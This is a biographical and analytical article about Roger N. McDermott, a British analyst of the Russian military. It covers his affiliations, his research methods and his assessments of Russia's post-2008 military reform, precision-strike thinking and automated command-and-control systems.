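# Roger N. McDermott, analyst of the Russian armed forces

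## Training, posts and way of working

Roger N. McDermott is a British analyst who studies the Russian armed forces, mainly through what Russian officers and military scientists publish in Russian. He wrote for many years for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, and by 2026 he was a senior fellow of the Saratoga Foundation, also in Washington. His subjects have included the security of Central Asia, the defence reform that Russia began in late 2008, precision weapons, computerised command and the war in Ukraine.

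McDermott trained in history, and his published biographies list no military service. Analysts like him use open sources such as military journals, official newspapers, procurement announcements and reports of exercises to try to work out what an army is planning and how far its plans have progressed. Their readers are mostly officials, staff officers and other researchers, many of whom do not read Russian.

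### Education and posts

McDermott has a degree in modern history from Oxford, according to a notice for a talk on how the Kremlin manages escalation in war. The talk was part of *Project Connect*, an online series that the Russia Strategic Initiative, a research group under US European Command, runs for a largely official audience. The notice gives no year for the talk or the degree. It calls him "Dr." but lists no doctorate, and his other biographies mention none either. The US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute files his work under "Mr". The notice also misspells his first name, so "Dr." may be another mistake.

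By the spring of 2011, McDermott held three posts. *Russia's Military Transformation* (2011), the Jamestown Foundation's announcement of a talk in Washington that April, lists him first as the foundation's Senior Fellow in Eurasian Military Studies. William Geimer founded Jamestown in 1984 and worked with Arkady Shevchenko, the highest-ranking Soviet official to defect. The foundation's *About Us* describes its purpose as informing policymakers and a wider public about societies that matter to the United States, using local and primary sources. McDermott contributed weekly assessments of security in Russia and Central Asia to *Eurasia Daily Monitor*, one of the foundation's main publications.

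He was also Senior International Research Fellow for the Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which studies foreign armed forces for the US Army. The office opened in 1986 as the Soviet Army Studies Office and took its present name in 1991. The historian Jacob Kipp, who appears beside McDermott in the 2011 announcement, also had ties to both FMSO and Jamestown. He had directed FMSO from 2003 to 2006 and was a weekly Jamestown columnist by 2011.

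McDermott's third post was as Honorary Senior Research Fellow in the Department of Politics and International Relations at the University of Kent in Canterbury. The announcement confirms that he held the title in April 2011 but gives no starting date. The end date is also unclear. The European Leadership Network's *Roger McDermott*, a profile that the London-based security network wrote some time after October 2011, omits Kent. It adds a post as affiliated senior analyst at the Danish Institute for International Studies in Copenhagen, a public research institute that advises on foreign and security policy. The Kent post may have ended by then, or the network may have shortened the list.

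In April 2016 he became a non-resident research fellow of the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Tallinn that focuses on the defence of Estonia and its region. His ICDS profile, from 2017 or later, still lists Jamestown and FMSO but not the Danish institute.

McDermott's ties had shifted towards British universities by October 2020, when he and Charles Bartles published *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*. The biography printed with that study lists him as a visiting senior research fellow in the Department of War Studies at King's College London and a research associate of the Institute of Middle East, Central Asia and Caucasus Studies at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. It still lists Jamestown but no longer includes FMSO, although Bartles was an FMSO analyst. An undated speaker's notice on APAN, a US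 Defense Department site for sharing information with partners, gives King's as McDermott's principal affiliation.

The Russia Strategic Initiative also lists McDermott as a guest lecturer on Russian military strategy at the Führungsakademie der Bundeswehr in Hamburg, the staff college where the German armed forces prepare officers for senior posts. The institute that published the 2020 study has its offices there. Honorary, visiting and non-resident fellowships usually involve loose ties rather than full-time work, which helps explain how he could hold so many at once.

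The move from Jamestown to Saratoga is the least documented step in McDermott's career. The Jamestown Foundation's *Fall 2022 Newsletter* (2022) still calls him a senior fellow. He had evidently left by late August 2025. National Security Journal's *Russia’s Military is ‘Fundamentally Vulnerable’*, an article about a paper he had written for Saratoga, refers to the time "when he worked for" Jamestown, and a reader's comment beneath it is dated 29 August 2025.

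Jamestown changed its leadership during that period. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) announced on 29 August 2023 that Peter Mattis would succeed Glen Howard, its president for twenty years, and that Howard would stay on as a senior fellow and adviser. Howard is now president and chairman of the Saratoga Foundation, according to *Glen's Substack*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory. Neither foundation gave a reason for McDermott's move in its notices. He may have followed Howard, a longtime colleague, and may have written for both foundations for a time.

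Jamestown and Saratoga address much the same readers but describe themselves differently. In a 2022 newsletter, Jamestown promised material "without political bias, filter or agenda", but also recommended another fellow's book as timely advice on preparing for Russia's break-up. Saratoga is more open about its cause. Reletter's *The Saratoga Foundation* reproduces its description of itself as a non-profit that educates US policymakers about the strategic importance of the war in Ukraine and about Russia's and China's struggle for mastery of Eurasia.

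Nearly all of McDermott's affiliations outside the universities are with institutions that serve Western governments or armed forces, and this affects the questions he asks. He and Bartles wrote their 2020 study to inform NATO's defence planners, and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, a research body of Norway's defence ministry, had supported an earlier version. He regularly discusses implications for NATO. He therefore usually reads Russian texts with a possible opponent's capabilities in mind, though this does not make his readings wrong.

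His editorial work has shifted with his interests. In 2011 he sat on the boards of two journals about the former Soviet region, *Central Asia and the Caucasus* and the *Journal of Power Institutions in Post-Soviet Societies*. The ICDS profile also lists *Russian Law & Politics*. By 2020 his biography no longer mentioned the Central Asian journal, and he was assistant editor of the *Journal of Slavic Military Studies*, which had also published his articles. The Russia Strategic Initiative lists the British Commission for Military History among his affiliations, along with an associate fellowship of the Royal Historical Society. *Roger N. McDermott*, a 2026 profile by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, gives him the letters FRHistS, which belong to full fellows of that society. It also names him as translator and editor of a book by the Soviet military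 thinker Aleksandr Svechin.

### Command and control, and the network

Much of what McDermott wrote while he held these posts concerns command and control (C2), the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders make decisions and direct forces. The General Staff, near the top of Russia's C2 system, is the central body that plans for and directs the armed forces. It has wider powers than the American Joint Staff, which assists the president's military advisers and does not command troops.

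Network-centric warfare speeds up command and control by connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons through one information network. Suppose a drone finds an enemy gun battery. In an older arrangement, the drone's crew reports to its own headquarters, which passes the report up, and the order to fire reaches the artillery by another route, perhaps after the enemy battery has moved. In a network-centric force, everyone who needs the location gets it at about the same time, and the commander can assign the target to whichever weapon is best placed.

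McDermott and Bartles take their formal definition of network-centric war from a 2018 Russian reference work by N. Tyutyunnikov, who treats it as a concept of operations that aims at information superiority. Tyutyunnikov expects the network to increase combat power by improving participants' knowledge of the situation, speeding up command and operations, and helping forces do more damage to the enemy, survive better and coordinate more closely.

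A related term, C4ISR, stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, taken as one capability. It covers most of what a network needs to work, from the reconnaissance drone to the computer on a commander's desk. McDermott and Bartles place C4ISR and network-centric warfare at the centre of Russian military modernisation after 2008. They report that Russian decision-making was largely paper-based before then.

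### Sources and their limits

McDermott also describes his sources most plainly in the 2020 study. He and Bartles relied almost exclusively on Russian military publications and professional journals. Their bibliography includes the defence ministry's theory journal, *Voyennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), its newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda* ("Red Star"), and the bulletin of the Academy of Military Sciences. It also includes commercial newspapers and *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye*, a military weekly whose writers are often more critical. They consulted the official *Military Encyclopedia* and *Military Dictionary* for the meaning of terms.

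The dictionaries matter because Western and Russian writers use different military terms. American officers learn a planning routine called the Military Decision-Making Process. Russian military writers use that phrase only when describing foreign armies, and the *Military Dictionary* has no entry for it. They treat "anti-access/area denial", a Western label for weapons that keep an enemy out of a region, the same way. A researcher who searched Russian journals for either term would find articles about NATO and might conclude that Russia had nothing comparable.

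McDermott and Bartles look at what a procedure does rather than what it is called. Every army must turn a commander's decision into instructions, and the Russian army does this through the *boyevoy prikaz*, or combat order. According to the dictionary entry, the order follows a set pattern. It outlines the forces involved and the likely course of action, states the mission and the plan, sets priorities and divides the tasks among subordinates. It should be brief and unambiguous. McDermott and Bartles use this pattern and the command structures that the reform created to reconstruct how decisions pass from the top of the armed forces to a battalion.

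This approach risks making loose habits look like a system, because it applies a foreign category to them. To avoid this, the authors use the American term in two senses. At the higher levels of command it means only the general way Russians reach decisions, while at the tactical level, above all in the battalion, it means a methodical procedure.

They had no access to current Russian military regulations, which are classified. They filled part of the gap with training books, such as one on the work of a battalion staff in battle, and by talking with officers from post-Soviet armies and watching them work. They also list the "Combat Regulations of the Ground Forces" among their sources, presumably in an older or openly available edition, though they do not specify which.

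McDermott uses interviews to fill gaps in the printed sources. His notes record conversations with retired Russian officers in Moscow in May 2017 and with Russian specialists in December 2016, as well as correspondence with retired officers in April 2019. Most of these people are unnamed, so other researchers cannot check what they told him. The retired officers' knowledge of the army may also be out of date.

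In October 2010 McDermott interviewed Vitaly Shlykov, a retired colonel whom he calls the intellectual father of the military reform, in Moscow. Shlykov told him that senior officers and politicians did not understand network-centric warfare especially well, but understood it well enough to use it to "put fire under" the Russian defence industry and to give the reform an overall aim. Someone who read only the journals could have taken the many articles on the subject as a sign of growing capability, when at that stage the idea was partly a means of putting pressure on manufacturers.

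Military journals are good evidence of what officers argue about, which problems they think urgent and what they would like to build. McDermott and Bartles sort the theorists who wrote after 1992 into loose camps. Traditionalists wanted to adapt the Soviet experience of the Second World War, modernisers favoured updating doctrine and equipment, and a more radical group was ready to rebuild the armed forces completely. An article by one of these theorists argues for one position in a dispute, and it is evidence of policy only when decisions, budgets or exercises are consistent with it.

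Such writing cannot establish that a brigade in the field can do what a colonel describes in *Voyennaya Mysl*. For that an analyst needs to see forces at work, and the 2020 study acknowledges how little there was to see. It found that Russia's intervention in Ukraine up to that time had revealed hardly anything network-centric, and that network-centric experiments made up a small part of Russian operations in Syria. It says the extent of progress "remains difficult" to gauge, but still describes a general advance towards a fuller capability. That judgement rests more on the direction of reform and procurement than on observed performance.

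McDermott works the same way in his later writing, but is more openly cautious. In a 2026 commentary for RUSI, *Russia’s Most Dangerous Military Adaptation Is Recovery*, he starts from a Russian divisional commander's assurance to Vladimir Putin that his troops were fighting almost without a break while some battalions recovered and trained. McDermott calls this Kremlin messaging, but he is interested in the wording, which treats recovery as something that goes on during combat. He then looks for the same idea in what officers write for one another, and finds it in a 2010 article by the head of a defence ministry research institute and in 2025 work from the General Staff's own academy. He concludes that part of the military-scientific establishment is trying to turn wartime experience into theory, but adds that this is "not evidence of mature force-wide capability".

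## From Central Asia to Russia's defence reform, to 2014

The Strategic Studies Institute lists three monographs by McDermott, all about Central Asia. He was also studying the Russian army well before Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. *Russian Military Reform, 1992-2002*, which he edited with Anne Aldis of the Conflict Studies Research Centre in Surrey, covers the first decade after the Soviet collapse. Russia became his main subject after the war with Georgia, although he was still writing about Kazakhstan in 2015.

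### Central Asia

In the 2004 monograph, McDermott proposed a regional programme to train and equip Central Asian armies, mainly their special forces, against terrorism. Kazakhstan's government calls its foreign policy "multi-vectored", meaning that it favours no single power. In the 2009 monograph, on the country's defence policy, he argued that this label does not fit how the government makes decisions on defence and security.

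He wrote the third, *Reassessing the Barriers to Islamic Radicalization in Kazakhstan* (2015), with Zhulduz Baizakova, a former Kazakh diplomat. It examines bombings and shootings in 2011 and 2012 that many commentators saw as the arrival of Islamist terrorism in a stable country. Baizakova and McDermott concluded that most of the violence was probably local crime. The attackers targeted police and security-service buildings rather than the public, several blew themselves up by accident, and the attacks showed no sign of coordination. In June 2011, for example, gunmen killed two policemen in a village in Aktobe province after the arrest of an associate. A deputy interior minister said the gang had been stealing oil from a pipeline and using religion as cover. Only one attack, a pair of bombs in the city of Atyrau that October, was claimed by a group. The group, Jund al-Khilafah, was little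 known and may have had as few as five members.

The evidence is weaker for some cases than for others. Reports described the first suicide bombing, in May 2011, as revenge for the treatment of Islamic extremists in prison, which is hard to class as ordinary crime. The authors draw their doubts about Jund al-Khilafah partly from Erlan Karin, a former secretary of the ruling party.

They also explain why radical Islam had made little headway. Kazakhs mix Islam with older steppe beliefs, the state is secular and few people can read the Koran in Arabic. They admit that this last factor is also a risk, because people who cannot read the text depend on preachers who may distort it.

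They advised Washington that American aid designed for the defence ministry would miss many of the people who needed it. Local police reached the scene first and suffered most of the casualties, and the specialist units that followed belonged to the security service or the interior ministry.

### The war with Georgia

Russia fought Georgia for five days in August 2008 over South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. It won, but the fighting exposed serious faults. McDermott (2008), in *Russia’s ‘Lessons’ from Georgia War*, reported that Russian units lacked proper communications, reconnaissance and targeting equipment. One commander reportedly had to borrow a journalist's satellite phone to reach his troops.

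The air force also struggled. In *Air Power and the Russian-Georgian conflict of 2008*, Lefebvre and McDermott describe how Russia lost a long-range bomber it had sent on a reconnaissance flight. Its crew were reportedly flight-test instructors, because the air force was short of qualified pilots. That December, Nikolai Makarov, the chief of the General Staff, said only five of 150 air force regiments were permanently ready for combat.

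Many of these problems came from the way the Soviet Union had prepared for a world war. The army kept many skeleton, or cadre, units, which had officers and equipment but few soldiers. In a major war the state would call up reservists to fill them. These units were of little use in a sudden, short conflict, and their officers had often commanded only on paper. During the Georgian war some officers refused orders, and the General Staff had trouble finding enough officers who could lead.

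Command was also slow, because orders passed from military district to army, division and regiment. In Georgia the staff of the North Caucasus Military District bypassed the middle of this chain and directed five reinforced regiments itself. Lefebvre and McDermott saw the later reform's shorter chain of command as a formal version of this improvised arrangement.

The reform plans predated the war with Georgia, which made them more urgent. Vladimir Putin appointed Anatoly Serdyukov, a former head of the tax service, as defence minister in 2007 to fight corruption and carry out reforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Reform and Defense Policy*. In November 2008 McDermott thought the lessons of Georgia might bring only minor changes to those plans. He also pointed out that the forces Russia already had in the North Caucasus could still overwhelm a rebuilt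 Georgian army.

### The New Look in numbers

President Dmitry Medvedev set out five priorities on 26 September 2008: permanently ready forces, better command and control, better training and education, modern weapons, and better pay and housing. On 14 October, Serdyukov announced the reorganisation, which became known as the New Look.

The reform centred on replacing divisions with brigades, which are smaller and were meant to move at short notice without waiting for reservists. The new chain of command had three levels: military district, operational command and brigade. *Russian Officers Against Military Reforms* (2020), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a planned cut in total strength from 1.2 million to 1 million. Most of the other figures below come from McDermott's *The Brain of the Russian Army*, a long paper for FMSO that he first prepared for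 a conference in May 2012 and later updated.

| | Before the reform | Plan in 2008 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total strength | 1.2 million | 1 million | The ministry said it had reached the target; McDermott doubted this |
| Officer posts | 355,000 | 150,000 | A new target of 220,000 in February 2011 |
| Ground forces | Divisions, including skeleton units | Permanent-readiness brigades | Serdyukov reported 85 brigades in December 2009; later estimates ran from 64 to 79 |
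| Military districts | Six | Six | Four from December 2010, each a joint command in wartime |

The officer cuts caused the most anger. Serdyukov said the officer corps was shaped like an egg, with too many colonels and lieutenant colonels in the middle, and he wanted it to be shaped like a pyramid. He planned for 150,000 officers in a force of one million, and justified that 15 per cent share by comparison with foreign armies. The ministry also planned to abolish more than 100,000 warrant officer posts, although warrant officers maintained nearly all the air force's aircraft.

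Even the size of the armed forces before the cuts was uncertain. According to official figures, officers held about 30 per cent of posts, but McDermott says they made up around 40 per cent of actual manpower. If both the number of officers and his percentage are right, fewer than 900,000 people were serving.

### From scepticism to the 2011 book

McDermott at first doubted that much reform would happen. In *The Power of Illusion*, a March 2009 paper for the French Institute of International Relations, he argued that the Kremlin used parades, bomber flights and naval visits to Latin America to create a false image of strength. He thought that, with the economy in trouble, the authorities would probably choose a marketing campaign over a reform programme. He took a similar view in his article on that year's Victory Day parade, *Russia’s Victory Day Parade Masking Decline* (2009).

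Dale Herspring, a political scientist at Kansas State University, was more hopeful. In December 2008 he predicted that the reform would work if the government paid for a professional force, weapons production improved sharply, and officers learned to delegate to sergeants and junior officers. He thought this government was more serious than its predecessors about building a Western-style military. In spring 2010 he and McDermott published *Serdyukov Promotes Systemic Russian Military Reform* in the journal *Orbis*. By then the ministry had broken up most of the divisions, and calling the programme mere publicity was no longer plausible.

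In October 2011, Jamestown published McDermott's book *The Reform of Russia's Conventional Armed Forces*, which traces the reform's origins and many changes of course. McDermott concentrates on officers, sergeants, military education and the weaknesses of the defence industry, and expects a long transition. The publisher's synopsis describes the reform as "genuine and systemic" but its long-term success as questionable. McDermott had thus accepted that the reform was real, and his doubts were now about whether the ministry could carry it through.

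### What worked and what failed

The FMSO paper gives a fuller account of these doubts. McDermott credits Serdyukov with simplifying the military districts, which he expected to reduce rivalry between the services and make joint operations easier. He also approves of the new military police, higher pay and the use of civilian contractors for cooking and cleaning, which gave soldiers more time to train. In his view, arguably the best thing about the reform was that it brought real change at all.

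The reform's worst failure was in developing sergeants. Western armies rely on experienced non-commissioned officers to train soldiers and keep discipline, while the Soviet and Russian armies left much of this to officers. The reform removed officers before sergeants were trained to take over. The ministry planned to send more than 2,000 recruits to a course in Ryazan lasting nearly three years, but only 254 had enrolled when it opened in December 2009. Some applicants for sergeants' courses could not do basic decimals. In an article of April 2011, the retired colonel Vitaly Shlykov called the result a "spineless army".

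Conscripts now served only twelve months and arrived in two drafts a year, so each brigade was constantly losing the soldiers it had just trained. Exercises showed that the standard brigade was too heavy to move quickly, and the General Staff then designed light, medium and heavy versions. McDermott thought the hurried conversion had produced small divisions rather than true brigades. By 2012 most ground brigades were undermanned, and he considered their "permanent readiness" purely notional.

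Officers fared little better. The ministry was expected to provide flats for those it dismissed but did not have enough, so it kept thousands "at the disposal of the commander", neither serving properly nor discharged. It later added officer posts, saying it needed officers for the new Aerospace Defence Forces. These forces had not been part of the original plan, but by late 2011 they were due to receive a fifth of the money for rearmament to 2020. McDermott read their creation as a sign that Russian planners were shifting their focus from small wars on the country's borders to a technologically advanced enemy.

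He traces most of these mistakes to a lack of reliable statistics. Soviet academies had largely stopped teaching military statistics by the 1930s, and secrecy also contributed. As a result, he argues, planners did not know how many people were serving or what they could do. They worked out the officer cuts without allowing for leave and sickness, and discovered the omission only during a large exercise in 2010. They also could not measure the results of their changes. He sums up the planning system with the phrase "*bardak* is the system", using the Russian word for chaos.

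This explains the reversals well but the achievements poorly, and McDermott finds it remarkable that the reform accomplished anything. Some of the errors also had a simpler cause, which was that the ministry converted the whole army without first trying out one brigade. It could have run that trial even without good statistics. McDermott also argues, citing conversations with unnamed retired officers, that weak analysis limits the General Staff's ability to learn from its wars. Yet he and Lefebvre had described how the ministry produced a sweeping programme within two months of the Georgian war, based partly on its lessons.

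McDermott also treats the ministry's use of outside ideas as a sign of weakness. A 2004 report by a team under Shlykov had listed fifteen features of leading armies that Russia's lacked, and Serdyukov acknowledged in 2009 that he was carrying out the report's most important proposals. But a minister who borrows a good plan from experts is not necessarily incompetent. A stronger criticism is that the ministry never explained how it would adapt foreign practice to Russian conditions.

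### What NATO should conclude

McDermott advised Western governments to treat Moscow's announcements about the reform with caution, because targets changed often and even Russian officers did not understand the aims. He also expected Russia to keep relying heavily on nuclear weapons while its conventional forces were weak.

Dieter Farwick, a retired brigadier general who had served at NATO headquarters, reviewed the 2011 book in *The Fog Of Russia's Military Reform*. He agreed with McDermott that weak conventional forces lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons, especially in the east, where Russia borders China. They also make Moscow less willing to give up its shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia's weakness therefore carried risks for NATO too. Farwick also agreed that eastern and western members of the alliance saw the Russian threat differently.

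Farwick praised the book warmly, but his claim that Georgia brought the Russians close to defeat goes well beyond McDermott's account of the war. Jamestown, which published the book, reported that the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum, had also given it a "glowing" review.

### Other readings of the reform

Several analysts rated the results more highly. Makarychev and Sergunin, in *Russian military reform*, acknowledge many drawbacks but see a clear shift from a Soviet-type army to a more compact, mobile and combat-ready one. Keir Giles and Andrew Monaghan conclude that Russia would miss many of its stated aims but still end up with much more capable forces. PONARS Eurasia's *The Russian Military under Sergei Shoigu*, written after Serdyukov's dismissal in November 2012, counts the reform among the most significant since the Second World War. It finds that the army had shed most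 of its Soviet legacy in organisation and manpower.

They disagreed with McDermott more about what to measure than about the facts. He compared the brigades with what the ministry had promised and with what a modern army needs, and they fell short on both counts. They looked far better compared with the army of 2008 or with Russia's neighbours, which was the more useful comparison for a government in Tbilisi or Kyiv. Dennis Blair, the US director of national intelligence, took this second approach in April 2009 when he told the Senate that the changes would let Russia "militarily dominate" most of its neighbours, RFE/RL reported.

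It was also unclear whether the reform had a purpose at all. McDermott's chapter in *The Russian Armed Forces in Transition* (2011) presents network-centric warfare as its undeclared aim, and the title of a related FMSO paper, *Russian Perspectives on Network-Centric Warfare*, calls it the key aim. This is hard to reconcile with his later description of a reform without a master plan. The FMSO paper of 2012-13 more modestly lists network-centric operations as one aspiration among many.

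He edited the 2011 volume with the Swedish scholars Bertil Nygren and Carolina Vendil Pallin, after a conference in Sweden in October 2010. The volume places the reform in a wider context than his own book does. Bettina Renz writes about relations between civilians and the military, Alexander Golts about conscription, and the economist Vasily Zatsepin about waste in defence policy. Zatsepin blames secrecy and the lack of modern statistical offices for irrational decisions and corruption, an argument McDermott later built on.

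### The lost years

McDermott's next collection, *The Transformation of Russia's Armed Forces* (2015), first appeared in March 2014 as an issue of the *Journal of Slavic Military Studies*. Its subtitle, *Twenty Lost Years*, refers to the period after the Soviet collapse when Russia repeatedly announced military reform but did not build a modern force. In *Russian military capabilities after 20 years of reform*, Renz dates the first plans to 1992 and describes further programmes over the next two decades. According to McDermott, the programmes before 2008 made the armed forces smaller and changed parts of their structure, but left the old mobilisation system in place, at least on paper.

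The generals' steady opposition was the main cause of the delay in reform, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. In its account, Boris Yeltsin had let them run the army as they wished, and Putin took office determined to change it but lost some of his resolve. In *The Secrets of Serdyukov’s Blitzkrieg*, Shlykov asks why it took a civilian minister to carry out the reform. The speed that McDermott criticised may have been part of the answer, since a slower programme would have given opponents more time to stop it.

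Only about seventeen years separate the end of the Soviet Union from the start of the New Look, so the "twenty" in the subtitle is either rounded up or includes some of Serdyukov's years as lost. McDermott had grounds for counting those years as lost. Sergei Shoigu, who replaced Serdyukov, brought back some divisions in spring 2013 and began surprise inspections to check the troops' readiness.

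## Precision weapons, automated command and AI, 2014 to 2022

Shoigu's surprise inspections proved useful in early 2014, when Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. They had become so frequent that another one near the border could hide preparations or put pressure on Kyiv. In his FMSO paper *Brothers Disunited*, McDermott (2015) counts them among Russia's advantages before the operation, along with its naval base in Crimea and its agents inside Ukraine's security service. Many Western commentators called the operation "hybrid warfare", a mixture of regular troops, irregular forces and propaganda. McDermott rejected the label, which Russian military writers used only for foreign armies. He saw the operation as a strong state exploiting a weak one during a political crisis. Kyiv never ordered its troops to resist, so the operation did not show how the Russian force would have fought.

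He also took the small size of Russia's commitment in Ukraine as a sign that its conventional forces were still weak. A chapter on the same subject followed in 2016. He had been writing about network-centric warfare since at least 2011, but from this point he wrote more about weapons and computers and less about brigades and sergeants.

His next large subject was conventional precision weapons, which he studied with the Norwegian researcher Tor Bukkvoll. Their *Russia in the Precision-Strike regime* (2017) traces the Russian debate back to the mid-1980s. Soviet officers were among the first to think through how such weapons would change war, but the state collapsed before it could buy them. Russia did not have working conventional cruise missiles until 2010. Economic growth then paid for a rearmament programme with three times the funding of earlier ones, and worsening relations with the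 West gave Russia a reason to rearm. In 2017 Shoigu promised thirty times as many precision weapons by 2020, which may be less impressive than it sounds because Russia had started with so few.

Most of the Russian writers whom Bukkvoll and McDermott studied were thinking about defence. Some saw precision weapons as an addition to nuclear deterrence, and others thought they might one day replace nuclear weapons. In 2011 McDermott had described the danger of Russia relying on nuclear weapons to make up for a weak army. If the second group was right, Russia would have less reason to do so. Bukkvoll and McDermott were cautious about how far this could go, because precision weapons were expensive, Russian factories could make only a limited number, and destroying a target does not guarantee the political result a government wants.

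### Slipchenko's sixth generation

Major General Vladimir Slipchenko (1935–2005) was the Russian theorist who put the most emphasis on precision weapons. Bartles explains Slipchenko's theory in *Foreword—How to Evaluate the Modernized Russian Military’s Performance in Ukraine* (Jamestown Foundation, 2022), which he wrote for McDermott's book of that year. Slipchenko divided the history of war into generations by main weapon: edged weapons, gunpowder, rifled guns, automatic weapons and nuclear weapons. He believed that a sixth generation began with the use of long-range missiles in the Falklands War of 1982 and took shape in the Gulf War of 1991 and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. In sixth-generation warfare, a state achieves its aims from a distance with non-nuclear precision weapons and information, and does not need a conventional ground force. Russians therefore also call it "non-contact"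 warfare.

Slipchenko illustrated the change with a railway bridge over a large river. In the Second World War, destroying one took about 4,500 sorties and 9,000 bombs. In Vietnam it took about 90 aircraft with 200 guided bombs, and in Yugoslavia in 1999 one aircraft with one cruise missile.

He concluded from this that massed armies would become easy targets and that words like "front" and "rear" would lose their meaning. An attacker would first destroy the enemy's precision weapons, power supplies and vital industries, and victory would no longer require occupying territory. Commanders would give only three orders: detect, decide and destroy.

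A missile launcher is harder to hit than a bridge, however, because forces must first find it and it may have moved by the time the order to fire arrives. McDermott (2021), in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, acknowledges that Russian forces had long struggled to find targets and hit them in time. Russia's answer was the reconnaissance-strike system, which links sensors, command posts and long-range weapons so that forces can do this faster. By 2021 McDermott believed that Russia had built a closely related reconnaissance-fire system and tested it in exercises, in Ukraine and in Syria.

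Slipchenko's opponents in Russia included Army General Makhmut Gareyev, the founder of the Academy of Military Sciences, who argued against adopting network-centric warfare at all. Other writers insisted that "war will remain war". McDermott reports these objections but finds Slipchenko's influence almost everywhere. In the 2021 paper he writes that such ideas "permeate" Russia's operations in Syria and are coming to fruition there.

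That is a stronger claim than he had made a year earlier. In their 2020 study, McDermott and Bartles saw changes in Syria, including fewer massed artillery barrages, more precision strikes and drones that checked the damage immediately. But they found that most operations there used unguided weapons and only a small part were networked experiments. McDermott's later chapter on the campaign, the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Entry to Sixth-Generation Warfare*, treats Syria as an opportunity for testing, since Russia did not need to hide its role there as it had in Ukraine. The chapter's subtitle uses the word "experiment", which fits this evidence better than "fruition".

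### How a decision becomes an order

The 2020 study is McDermott's closest look at what happens between detecting a target and destroying it. By then the reform had cut the stages an order passed through from sixteen to five. In wartime the commander of each military district controlled nearly all the forces in the area, while the General Staff kept direct control of only a few, such as the airborne troops. The top of the system still depended heavily on Putin. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said that during the Syrian campaign he reported to Shoigu every morning and evening, that Shoigu briefed Putin, and that Putin set the objectives.

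McDermott and Bartles describe the process at the tactical level, in a battalion or brigade, in more detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The commander receives a mission and decides personally how to carry it out. The decision covers which enemy forces to destroy, with what and in what order, the tasks of each part of the unit, and the lines and times that coordinate them.
2. The commander draws the plan on a map, usually choosing from manoeuvres that the troops have already rehearsed, and then goes with senior subordinates to look at the ground.
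3. The staff sends out warning orders, requests supplies and compares the strength of the two sides. It adjusts the plan until the calculated chance of success is high enough.
4. The chief of staff completes the map and signs it together with the commander. The map is the order, sometimes with two or three pages of text attached.

The comparison in the third step is called the correlation of forces and means. Staffs express force size, weapons, training, terrain, morale and combat experience as figures, then use them to calculate the probability of success and the likely rate of advance. For many smaller problems, they traditionally used nomograms, printed charts with several scales. An officer lays a ruler across the known values and reads off the answer, such as the length of a march or the number of shells a task needs. Computers now do much of this work.

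In the American process, the staff develops several plans and the commander picks one, so a good staff can make up for a poor commander. The smaller Russian staff cannot easily do this. Russian staff officers also often command the troops of their own branch, as if an American brigade's intelligence officer also commanded its intelligence company.

McDermott and Bartles compare the Russian method to American football, where a team practises a set of plays and the quarterback calls one just before the ball moves. The Russian playbook is a series of manuals called the "Combat Regulations of the Ground Forces". They liken the American military method to a coach who stops after every play, asks the assistants for options and then approves a written plan.

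The playbook's disadvantage is rigidity. NATO armies teach junior leaders the "commander's intent", the result the commander wants, so that they can improvise if the plan or the radios fail. McDermott and Bartles found that lower-level Russian commanders have little or no such concept and instead receive explicit conditions for success.

In return, McDermott and Bartles argue, the Russian army gains speed. Russian planners estimated that the most advanced foreign armies needed eight hours to produce a battle plan, and they aimed to do it in under six. McDermott and Bartles also report that Russian commanders tend to wait until they have enough information before they begin to plan, while NATO commanders start as the information comes in, so a Russian headquarters could plan faster and still finish later. Their account of this delay rests partly on what Western officers saw of Russian peacekeepers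 in the Balkans, published in 2003, and it may not hold for a fast-moving battle or for officers trained since the reform.

If the habit has survived, it matters most when an enemy attacks the network. The authors expected jamming and cyberattacks to hurt Russian commanders more than NATO ones, and saw no sign that Russia's large exercises prepared officers for such attacks.

### The YeSU-TZ

Automated command and control systems are computers and communications that gather battlefield data, help staffs plan, and pass on orders. Soviet theorists had wanted such a system since the early 1970s. In 2000 Putin ordered industry to develop the YeSU-TZ, a unified system for the tactical level, and a group of companies under the Sozvezdiye concern took on the work. The system was meant to provide tablets for squads and platoons, and vehicle-mounted laptops for commanders at company level and above.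 The screens would show friendly and enemy positions in near real time. Units would enter their losses, fuel, ammunition and morale, and the system would combine these reports for higher headquarters.

In 2010 soldiers testing the equipment with a brigade at Alabino, near Moscow, complained that the displays were too complicated to use. Officials publicly admitted that they doubted the system would survive in combat. During Kavkaz 2012, a large exercise in southern Russia, testers listed more than 200 faults, and the General Staff recommended cancelling the contract. Dmitry Rogozin, who oversaw the defence industry for the government, won the companies more time.

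The testers blamed 160 of the faults on human error, and the ministry responded with more training. Some of these may have been design faults, since users had found the displays too difficult two years earlier. McDermott and Bartles argue that the whole problem arose because generals, officials and manufacturers had not worked together on the design.

Cost and production capacity were also obstacles. Equipping one brigade cost an estimated 8 billion roubles, about $123 million, and industry could equip three brigades a year. At that rate, equipping even 64 brigades, the lowest estimate of the army's size after the reform, would have taken more than twenty years.

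The YeSU-TZ also had to work with systems that other parts of the armed forces had bought for themselves. The airborne troops had Andromeda-D, and army and corps headquarters were receiving Akatsiya-M. Separate systems directed artillery and air defence. In 2017 two Russian specialists, A. Ya. Oleynikov and I. I. Chusov, pointed out that Russia had no equivalent of NATO's common standards for exchanging data. They warned that Russia might lose command and control altogether in a network-centric war.

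McDermott and Bartles took this criticism seriously but were more optimistic. They expected new systems to be sufficiently integrated between 2025 and 2030. The National Defence Management Centre, which opened in Moscow in December 2014 to connect the leadership with the forces in real time, would probably have full links to lower headquarters by 2027, they thought. They pointed to the Kavkaz 2016 exercise, where the ministry and the General Staff said the new equipment had performed well, though both had an interest in saying so.

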